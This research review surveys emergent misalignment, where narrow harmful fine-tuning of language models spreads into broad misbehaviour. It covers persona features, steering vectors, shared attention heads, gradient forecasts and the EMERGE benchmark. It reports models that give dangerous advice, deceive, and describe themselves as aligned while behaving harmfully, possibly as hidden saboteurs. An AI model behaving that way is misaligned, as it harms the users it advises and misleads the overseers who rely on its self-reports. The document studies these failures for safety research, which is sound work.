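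The team also kept the conversations from the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved seven of them. The spread therefore depended on which answers the training rewarded, and the topics and format of the conversations weren't enough to cause it.

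Some of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when the team compared only cases in which neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't account for most of the gain.

The good behaviour also seemed harder to remove. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without this reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long period of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, so the comparison doesn't show that the beneficial data was responsible.

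Here 5% of the data had a broad effect, whereas diluting insecure code with harmless chat stopped the misbehaviour from showing up in ordinary chat. The likely reason is that the harmless chat directly contradicted the misbehaviour by showing the model answering decently. The ordinary reinforcement-learning data probably contained little that rewarded dishonesty, so it didn't teach the model to limit its new honesty to health questions.

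### What each account has to add

The inferred-context account needs a rule, stated in advance, for which contexts share a speaker. Grouping contexts by meaning doesn't work for instructions that mean the opposite of the training prompt. To explain the coin flip, the account must also assume that the model makes inferences about events in the conversation, not only about the assistant.

The account also requires a lower starting probability for the careful assistant than the 98% in the first section's example. From 98%, examples of good behaviour could raise that probability by only two points. The gain on the coding test was 26 points, so the default speaker must have been much less reliable than the 98% figure implies, at least on such tasks.

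The shared-parameter account has the opposite problem. It easily explains why a behaviour leaks into other contexts, but doesn't by itself explain why one would stay where it was trained. Contrasting examples confine the behaviour in the linear example, and a distinctive prompt could help to confine it even without them. If the cue unit in that example had an activation of 3 instead of 1, training only on the bad examples would end with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and a plain question would produce an output of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

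O'Brien and colleagues found that their model often still misbehaved when they negated the training prompt or replaced its invented word with ordinary English synonyms. A rule based only on meaning or only on the exact token would not explain both results, because negation reverses the meaning and the synonyms remove the token. How reliably either altered prompt triggered misbehaviour also varied widely between training runs on the same data.

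## What changes inside the model, and whether it amounts to one character

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write, but the inferred-context account also predicts that training reversibly shifts a few of a model's existing representations of character. Researchers have found such representations in several models, but they have also found that misaligned models contradict themselves in ways that are hard to attribute to one character.

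### Features for toxic and sarcastic characters

Superposition makes the individual numbers in an activation hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that helps with this. Researchers train it to approximate each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature. On any given token, nearly all features have a strength $a_i$ of zero. Researchers find out what a feature tracks by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

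In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pre-training text. They compared each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most across nine misaligned models. They then tested each feature by adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction, $d_i$, at every token. Ten features stood out because adding any one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned, while at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

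The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations makes the model answer like a comically evil character. The feature's activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the training data was malicious and the model's misalignment score was still zero, so it doesn't seem to be merely a reaction to harmful answers.

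Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. One activates most strongly on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on sarcastic lines from fictional characters. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Training on obviously wrong answers tended to strengthen the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong ones tended to strengthen a feature for understatement. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any fine-tuned model, so even this study doesn't describe a single bad character.

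The team also repaired the insecure-code model by training it further on good examples. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, secure code had cut its misalignment to 0.1% and good health advice to 0.5%. We would expect such a quick repair if the damage lay in a few representations, but it's hard to reconcile with the strict view that fine-tuning is conditioning. In the first section's table, each insecure answer shifts the odds towards the malicious coder, relative to the careful assistant, by a factor of 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01), while each secure answer shifts them back by a factor of only 9.9 (0.99 divided by 0.1). On those figures, cancelling 6,000 bad examples would take nearly 12,000 good ones, but real training gives much more weight to recent examples.

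### Tracing the features to web pages

Vetter and colleagues applied the method to four open models, which they fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. For each model, they took the features that changed most, picked 25 to 39 whose descriptions sounded relevant, and steered the model with each one. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment. The table compares the misalignment rate from the strongest feature in each model with the highest rate from fine-tuning.

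| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers, steering (%) | Misaligned answers, fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 24.6 |

Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing the model. But how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature didn't predict how well steering with it worked, so a feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one that caused it during fine-tuning. In the reverse test, subtracting one Gemma 2 feature cut misalignment to about 1%, but subtracting the features that most strongly caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't repair it across all three subjects.

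To see what kind of text these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by each feature's average strength. The top pages included profiles of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The pages came from an open collection, used as a substitute because the developers haven't published their pre-training text. The ranking can't show that such pages taught the model the feature.

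As the second section described, fine-tuning on such pages did not cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from them did. At the same learning rate, pairs based on the villain feature's pages made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages. The content therefore mattered, but the format or the machine-written phrasing also caused some of the misalignment.

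Training on the raw pages strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but usually not enough to put it among the 200 features that rose most. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches a character from pre-training to the assistant's role, which training on web pages wouldn't do.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

An autoencoder finds features without anyone naming them in advance. Chen and colleagues started from named traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The model answers the same questions under prompts that ask for a trait and prompts that ask for its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the two average activations over the answers:

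$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Zhao and colleagues use the same term for an average that uses neither answers nor subtraction. According to Lu and colleagues, this earlier work showed that such directions can control a model's traits and that post-training can shift a model along them, often in unexpected ways.

Prompts and training move the model along matching directions. This fits the view that training works like a lasting prompt, which would be hard to defend if the directions were unrelated. But the match doesn't show that the model inferred anything during training, because writing sarcastically probably requires much the same internal state whether a prompt or a weight change caused it.

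Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters instead of single traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and jester, and asked 240 questions under every prompt. They averaged the activations from the answers that a second model judged to be in character, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Only 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles.

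The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the reviewers' end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average over all the roles. When they steered models away from the assistant along this axis, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

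Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. Models stayed near the assistant end during coding and how-to questions but drifted away from it when users were distressed or asked them to reflect on their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre answers without reducing the models' capabilities.

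The axes of character probably come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's answers through the version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, they found nearly identical leading directions. This shows how the earlier model processes text from these characters, but it might not write them the same way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors appear very early in pre-training and still work when researchers add them to the later chat model. In Apertus, an open model, however, early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the chat version.

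### Blocking the directions during training

Nadaf tested more directly whether bad training uses the directions that prompts use. Nadaf ran the same answer through the original Qwen2.5-14B after a prompt describing a dangerously reckless speaker and again after one describing a cautious speaker, so any difference in the answer's activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four subjects, including code, and got a small set of directions for each. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Similar sets for writing style overlapped even more across subjects, but 82% of what the persona sets shared lay outside what the style sets shared.

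Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the original model at increasing strengths, and the rate rose to 45.4% with nearly all answers still coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect. Nadaf had found the directions before any bad training, so they can't be a by-product of it.

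The blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice. The share of its answers that followed the training fell from 90% to zero, so it had no narrow habit to spread. A model fine-tuned on a harmless task with the same directions removed still learned that task fully, which suggests that the removal prevented bad advice in particular. Nadaf cautions that neither figure is independent evidence, because both come from the same alignment scores as the main result.

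When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model that had already learned the bad advice, misalignment fell by only 36%, so either the rest arises in other ways or removal works less well at that stage. Nadaf also left the activations alone and stopped the weights from changing along those directions. This had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The weights could already write along those directions, so training may only have had to change their inputs.

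The persona directions partly overlap with the assistant axis, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565. When Nadaf removed only the part that doesn't overlap, misalignment still fell to zero, so becoming reckless involves more than becoming less like an assistant.

Pushing a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning can increase misalignment, even though it seems gentler than removing the direction. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the push.

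### Common structure in separately trained models

If different harmful datasets lead a model to adopt the same character, separately trained models should change in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models had similar directions for misalignment, and that they could use this similarity to suppress misbehaviour across models (recounted in Haseeb and Tahir, 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*).

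The same researchers showed that a very small change to the weights is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They trained a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix $W$. Such an adapter consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$, and changes the matrix's output on an activation $h$ from $Wh$ to

$$Wh + (a \cdot h)\, b$$

The adapter always adds a vector along $b$, and the input determines only how much it adds. Misalignment can thus come from one fixed direction that the adapter applies to every input with a large enough $a \cdot h$. This is as easy to describe as a change of character as it is to describe as overlap.

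Nadaf found that bad training had moved the activations of three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B in nearly the same direction. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also rely on the same components. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B. For each fine-tune, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards misalignment. The same three heads were among the five with the largest effect in every fine-tune. If five of the 368 heads were picked at random for each model, all three models would share about 0.001 heads on average. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after they replaced each fine-tune's top five heads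 with the original model's.

| Bad advice about | All heads fine-tuned | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Haseeb and Tahir found that moving the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another restored 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on which answers the model preferred. These tests used only nine prompts.

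Some of the common structure may come from learning to give advice in a particular format, rather than from a common character. Nadaf used the medical, financial and sports datasets that Turner and colleagues had released, as did Haseeb and Tahir, and all three datasets consist of advice. Nadaf's random adapters don't rule out this explanation, because they weren't trained on good advice in the same format. Haseeb and Tahir did train a model on good medical advice, and replacing the five heads hardly changed its preferences, which is some evidence against the format explanation.

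Training on insecure code often seems to change a model differently from training on other datasets. Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated in Olmo. In OpenAI's study, insecure code produced the most unusual pattern of behaviour and of active features. The evidence for shared structure is therefore strongest among datasets that suggest the same kind of person and are also similar in other ways.

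### Models that describe themselves as aligned

Some misaligned models say they are misaligned when asked, as we would expect of a person who openly gives malicious advice. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.67, where 1 means fully misaligned, after training on wrong answers to trivia questions.

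In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that whether the changes amount to one character depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code and on bad security and legal advice never chose it. They call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas.

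They also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented one of the opposite kind and asked which it would be more likely to write. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B as percentages.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Recognised its own harmful answers | Recognised its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 95 | 90 | 59 |
| Extreme sports | 81 | 81 | 59 |
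| Bad medicine | 76 | 67 | 57 |
| Insecure code | 1 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad security advice | 10 | 30 | 71 |
| Bad legal advice | 14 | 41 | 65 |

(The first three figures in the last column rest on very few answers.)

The inverted models' self-descriptions may be more accurate than they seem. Weckauff and colleagues measured the share of questions on which a model gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The Qwen model trained on insecure code scored 65%. If every question carried the same risk, a model that answered harmfully only 10% of the time would score the same, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, and it would be accurate for such a model to describe itself as resembling the aligned AI. Real questions differ in risk, so the actual rate is probably higher. This can't explain the whole contrast, because the security and legal models scored 97% and 92%, at least as high as most of the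 models that described themselves as misaligned.

A single character could still explain the results if the inverted group learned to play a secretive one. A saboteur who hides security holes in code would also claim to be trustworthy. As Vetter and colleagues note, the team that made the legal and security datasets had filtered out openly harmful answers, so those examples might suggest concealment too. But this explanation came after the result, and the datasets differ in other ways. All three datasets in the coherent group came from one research team, and none in the inverted group did. Comparing that team's medical advice with the subtly harmful medical advice that Vetter and colleagues used would test the explanation. If concealment matters, the subtler set should produce a model that calls itself aligned.

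The activations suggest that harmful behaviour and self-description are partly separate. Within each Qwen model, the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless answers is nearly at right angles to the one that distinguishes bad from good self-ratings. This is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in so large a space are usually nearly at right angles, and the two kinds of answer come from very different tasks. Comparing models gives stronger evidence. The harmful-behaviour direction of the medical model, which calls itself misaligned, has a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, which don't. Models can therefore share much of a direction for harm and still describe themselves differently.

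### What happens to the other characters

A model that describes itself inconsistently could still be playing one odd character. Persona-model collapse would affect every character the model plays, and Costa and Vicente see it in the extreme ratings on their moral questionnaire.

Two numbers summarise each model's answers as 100 different people. Susceptibility is how much the average rating for an item varies between people, and it rose by 70% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code. Robustness is the inverse of how much the rating varies when the same person answers the same item again, and it fell by 75%. It also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of that loss comes from fine-tuning in general. Large swings were more common after insecure code, however. GPT-4o's highest and lowest ratings for the same person and item differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared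 with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

In the first result, the ratings moved to the ends of the scale, so two people who would have answered 2 and 3 might now answer 0 and 5. "Collapse" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the characters became cruder, not identical. If the model could no longer tell people apart, their average ratings should become more alike, and susceptibility should fall.

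A second questionnaire, about personality instead of morals, gives cleaner evidence that harmful data matters. GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 30% of the time originally, 27% after training on secure code and 60% after training on insecure code. The effects were much smaller with other harmful datasets and gentler training. In two Qwen models, susceptibility rose 4% to 16% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and fell slightly after good medical advice. A general failure to follow instructions probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's results, because the model answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple table-lookup task after each kind of training.

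Costa and Vicente also looked for damage in Qwen3's activations. They recorded one activation for each of 1,000 character prompts and measured how widely the characters vary, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along the $i$-th independent direction. Four directions with equal variation give a ratio of 4. If the amounts are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio falls to about 1.9. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged, so a drop must have some other cause. In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. With one training run for each dataset, this is weak evidence of lasting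 damage to the model's characters.

The questionnaires are also evidence against the idea that the model simply becomes a villain. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic people, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated both highly. This fits the finding by Weckauff and colleagues that training on insecure code produces a model that calls itself aligned. A secretive saboteur character could explain the high ratings equally well.

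### Whether a shared direction favours either account

The toxic persona feature represents a kind of character, but the network also uses it to process many different inputs. Steering shows that strengthening the feature causes misbehaviour, which is consistent with both accounts, but not why training strengthened it.

The two explanations can even be the same calculation. Suppose a network had one adjustable number $\theta_z$ for each possible speaker $z$, shared by all inputs, and gave each speaker a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_z}$. For a training answer $y$ to input $x$, the gradient that makes the answer more probable is

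$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_z} = P(z \mid x, y) - P(z \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the speaker's probability after seeing the answer minus the probability before. In the first section's example of unrequested insecure code, the difference is −0.58 for the careful assistant, +0.35 for the malicious coder and +0.23 for the novice. An ordinary gradient step on these shared numbers would therefore raise the same speakers as inference does, by an amount that depends on the step size. If the user had asked for the insecure code, all three values would be close to zero.

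In a network like that, no experiment on the speaker numbers could distinguish between the accounts. Real networks also have shared directions that don't represent any speaker, and training can move those too. For example, Blank and colleagues' student models learned random steering vectors.

Real networks also combine traits differently from the toy network, where each speaker's traits always appear together because training changes only the speakers' probabilities. In the fine-tuned models, one trait can appear without another. For example, a model may give harmful advice without describing itself as harmful. Training must therefore be able to change individual traits as well as select between whole characters. This favours the shared-parameter account over any version of the inferred-context account in which the model settles on one existing character. It is less of a problem for a version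 in which the model infers each trait separately, but that version would need a way to specify in advance which traits a dataset implies.

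## Whether the spread can be predicted before training

Predicting spread before training tests either account better than explaining it afterwards. Earlier sections described two predictions from the original model's activations, one based on a prompt's distance from the default persona and the other on a question's distance from the training examples. Researchers have also tried to predict spread from how well a model learned the trained behaviour, from which layers training could change, and from gradients.

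### A straight line between two subjects

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* trained five models from four families on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. It then measured how often each model showed the same behaviour on the trained subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. It repeated this with many training settings, including learning rates that differed by a factor of up to a million.

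To compare the two rates, they converted both to the probit scale. This scale replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On it, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 98% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for this conversion, the relation they tested is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

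The table works through two invented lines, both with $\alpha = -1$.

| Rate on trained subject | Probit value | Rate on other subject, slope 0.5 | Rate on other subject, slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 7% | 11% |
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | 31% | 23% |
| 98% | 2 | 50% | 31% |

When training could change every layer, the results for all five models fell close to one line for each pair of subjects. For medicine and home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning altered the slope by at most 0.13. These settings therefore reduce the spread mainly by teaching the model less. This might also explain some reports that the breadth of emergent misalignment depends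 on the fine-tuning method, if some methods teach the bad behaviour better than others.

The researchers also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth model's results. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. Some models fit poorly. For example, after training on extreme sports, OLMo's slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

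This prediction requires several models already trained on the same kind of data, and the new model's own rate on the trained subject, so it isn't quite a forecast made before training. It could still save a developer from testing every subject.

### Why the line and the layers point to different accounts

The shared line fits an account based on data and persona. The five models have different weights, but the same pair of subjects gives nearly the same slope in each, so the slope seems to depend on the data and on what all the models learned from similar text.

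A simple model shows how such a line could arise. Suppose training changes a single quantity $t$, such as how reckless the assistant is, and a question on subject $d$ gets a bad answer when $t$ plus some random variation exceeds a threshold $a_d$. If the variation follows a bell curve with spread $s_d$, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_d) = \frac{t - a_d}{s_d}$$

Both rates depend on $t$, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line, and any setting that changes only $t$ moves the model along that line. The quantity $t$ could describe a character, but it could equally be how far training has moved the activations along a direction that both subjects use.

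The simplest version of the speaker formula predicts a mild bend instead of a straight line. Suppose a reckless speaker gives bad advice on 90% of medical questions and 45% of repair questions, a careful speaker never does, and the probability of each speaker doesn't depend on the question. The repair rate is then always half the medical rate. On the probit scale, the average slope of this relation falls from 0.76 between medical rates of 10% and 50% to 0.43 between 50% and 90%. A straight line could still fit such a bend well, so it would be worth comparing the two shapes directly. The inferred-context account could also fit a straight line by letting the speaker's probability depend on the question.

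The effect of layers fits an account based on shared parameters, because the choice of which layers to train has nothing to do with who wrote the examples. When the researchers trained only three consecutive layers, the slope for unsafe advice was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. For OLMo, trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three.

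The gap between early-layer and late-layer models is largest when both have learned the behaviour well. The researchers paired early-layer and late-layer models whose rates of unsafe answers on the trained subject were within two percentage points of each other. Across all pairs, the late-layer model's rate on other subjects was lower by a median of 2 points. Among pairs in which both models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the questions on the trained subject, it was lower by a median of 28 points.

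The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer factual questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Nobody in those data is reckless or malicious, so at least part of the layer effect is probably a general property of fine-tuning.

Two results complicate this explanation. Sycophancy spread almost completely, appearing at nearly the same rate on every subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. The choice of layers therefore matters for some behaviours and not others. In addition, steering the model with a direction for unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Better access to the direction for bad character therefore does not fully explain why early-layer training spreads further.

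### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues studied how harm varies across both questions and models. They found that broad harm generally increased as training loss fell, which fits the idea that training spreads more when a model learns the data better.

As an earlier section described, changing the learning rate schedule did not produce a much less harmful model at a similar training loss, but a test with fewer questions could have suggested otherwise. On 24 questions from a set about harmful behaviour, the largest alignment advantage of a run with lower training loss over one with higher loss was 14 points out of 100. When all 320 questions were used, the largest such advantage was 1.5 points.

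They were better able to predict scores on individual questions. They recorded the original model's activations on each question and measured their strength along 150 random directions. Then they fitted a regression to the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions and used it to predict the rest. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. Activations from a model with only pre-training worked about as well as those from the chat model.

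This method, too, needs some of a fine-tuned model's answers before it can predict others. The activations also reflect a question's subject, and some subjects give a model more opportunity to say something harmful. Showing that the activations add anything would require comparing the regression with one based only on the question's text. Different training sets also led to different patterns of harm across questions, so the pattern can't depend on the original model alone.

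Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on the prompts, before it produced any answer. They found the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts and tried to rebuild each test prompt's shift from those directions. At the last token of the prompt, the rebuilt and real shifts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. So fine-tuning had shifted the activations in broadly similar ways on training and test prompts.

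A test prompt's later shift was easier to rebuild if its activations in the original model already lay mostly along the main directions of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation, compared with about 3% for random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. We would expect this under the shared-parameter account, but the overlap predicts how activations move, not whether the answers become harmful. The evidence comes from only three combinations of training and test data, all with Qwen models.

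The task may matter more than the subject in predicting how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments that varied both the task and the subject of the test questions. Misalignment remained substantial when the subject changed but the task stayed the same, and it fell sharply when the task changed, even if the subjects were similar. A forecast that assumes a malicious speaker wouldn't obviously predict this, because such a person could do harm in any task.

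### Forecasts from gradients

In the first section's formula, how a training step spreads depends on the inner product of two gradients. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured a compressed version of this quantity. They compared the gradients of the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples from the original emergent misalignment study with those of harmful answers that insecure-code models had given to ordinary questions.

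They then measured how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where chance is 50%. In the fine-tuned models, the figure was 60.4% for Qwen and 86.5% for Mistral. However, those gradients come from models that training had already made misaligned. In Qwen before fine-tuning, the figure was only 55.2%, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

The method may also miss some of the signal because, to save computing time, it uses only the last four blocks of the network. In the experiments above, training on late layers spread unsafe advice least. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing on maths problems, so earlier layers might still be more informative about misalignment.

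Gradients were more useful for choosing data. The same team scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and trained models from three families on the rest. Attacks that search for near-gibberish strings succeeded less often against these models, by up to 22%, and the method worked better than asking a language model to pick out unsafe examples. Much of what it removed looked harmless, such as failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, and would be hard to identify by asking who would write it.

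Judging the author would also have failed to predict a finding by Zhang and colleagues. They took chemistry questions from a public forum and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some.

### How measurement changes the result

A forecast of how far training will spread is useful only if the spread is measured well. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* scored the same answers twice, first with a judge model that looked for dangerous advice and then with the standard test from the original emergent misalignment work. Of about 547,000 answers to medical and home-repair questions, the first method rated 25.4% unsafe and the second 4.3%. By the first method, unsafe answers about home repairs were 34 to 96 percentage points more common in models trained on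 bad medical advice than in models trained on good advice. By the second, the difference was at most 10 points.

These figures probably differ because a careless tip about wiring can injure someone without sounding malicious. The answers clearly show that bad advice spreads, but they are much weaker evidence that the model becomes hostile. Both methods produced straight lines, so the linear relation seems more reliable than the level of harm.

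Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to make such comparisons more informative with a benchmark called EMERGE. It replaces the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours:

- hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination
- dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to humans and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

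The benchmark has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour $b$, it compares the rate before training, $r_b$, with the rate afterwards, $r_b'$:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. This scaling can make small changes look large. For example, Gemma 4 31B already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the relevant items, so an average rise of 12 percentage points produced a score of 0.425.

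The researchers trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. For the four behaviours that a judge checks against a reference answer, harmful training raised the scores by 0.26 on average, while the controls' scores hardly changed. The harm therefore comes from the answers and not merely from further training on those prompts.

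EMERGE reports capability, coherence and refusals separately, because a model can give a wrong answer without having become dishonest. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift in misalignment, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, which may explain part of that shift. Coherence fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 points in Qwen3 8B. EMERGE excludes incoherent answers from the behaviour scores, so the answers it scores may not be representative of what these models write.

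Different datasets produced different profiles. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions from the original study, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18. Models trained on wrong maths answers also averaged zero, although this training had raised deception by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues then compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

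The single rate still tracked the overall amount of change well. Its rank correlation with the average of the eight shifts was 0.84. But if every dataset made the model adopt the same villainous persona, the profiles should have the same shape and differ only in strength. Profiles were more alike among the most misaligned models, perhaps because those models had little room to differ. A supporter of the inferred-context account could say that each dataset suggests a different kind of person, but this would count as a forecast only if they wrote down the expected profiles before training.

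EMERGE's ranking of models also doesn't account for how well each one learned the trained behaviour. Qwen3.8 27B had an average shift of only 0.001, possibly because it barely learned the behaviour rather than because its good conduct is unusually robust. After training on hallucinated answers, it didn't hallucinate any more often in a check of only 23 questions on subjects outside the training data, whereas Ministral hallucinated almost every time. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA has less effect on Qwen because of its unusual architecture.

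### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A direct test would independently vary what the training examples suggest about their author and how much their gradients overlap with the gradients of harmful answers to unrelated questions. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Training examples | Low gradient overlap | High gradient overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a decent author | Neither account predicts much spread | Only the shared-parameter account predicts spread |
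| Suggest a malicious author | Only the inferred-context account predicts spread | Both accounts predict spread |

Researchers could start with a large pool of examples and ask people who don't know the purpose of the study to judge the character of each example's author. They would then measure gradient overlap across all layers of the original model and choose four sets of examples to fill the table. The sets should match in subject, task, format, length and the probability the original model assigns to the answers. Finally, they would train on each set until the loss had fallen by the same amount, and measure several behaviours against a matched control.

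Some existing experiments cover parts of this design. In a 2024 study described by Reddy and colleagues, He and colleagues trained a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The chosen examples included many lists and maths questions, which hardly suggest a malicious author. The study is in effect a comparison within the table's top row, and its result favours the shared-parameter account. But it measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model can comply without becoming hostile in general.

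The class request in the insecure-code experiments and the choice of layers also each cover only part of the design. No published study seems to have varied both properties independently, although one may exist. Domingues and colleagues similarly complain that the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training setups, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

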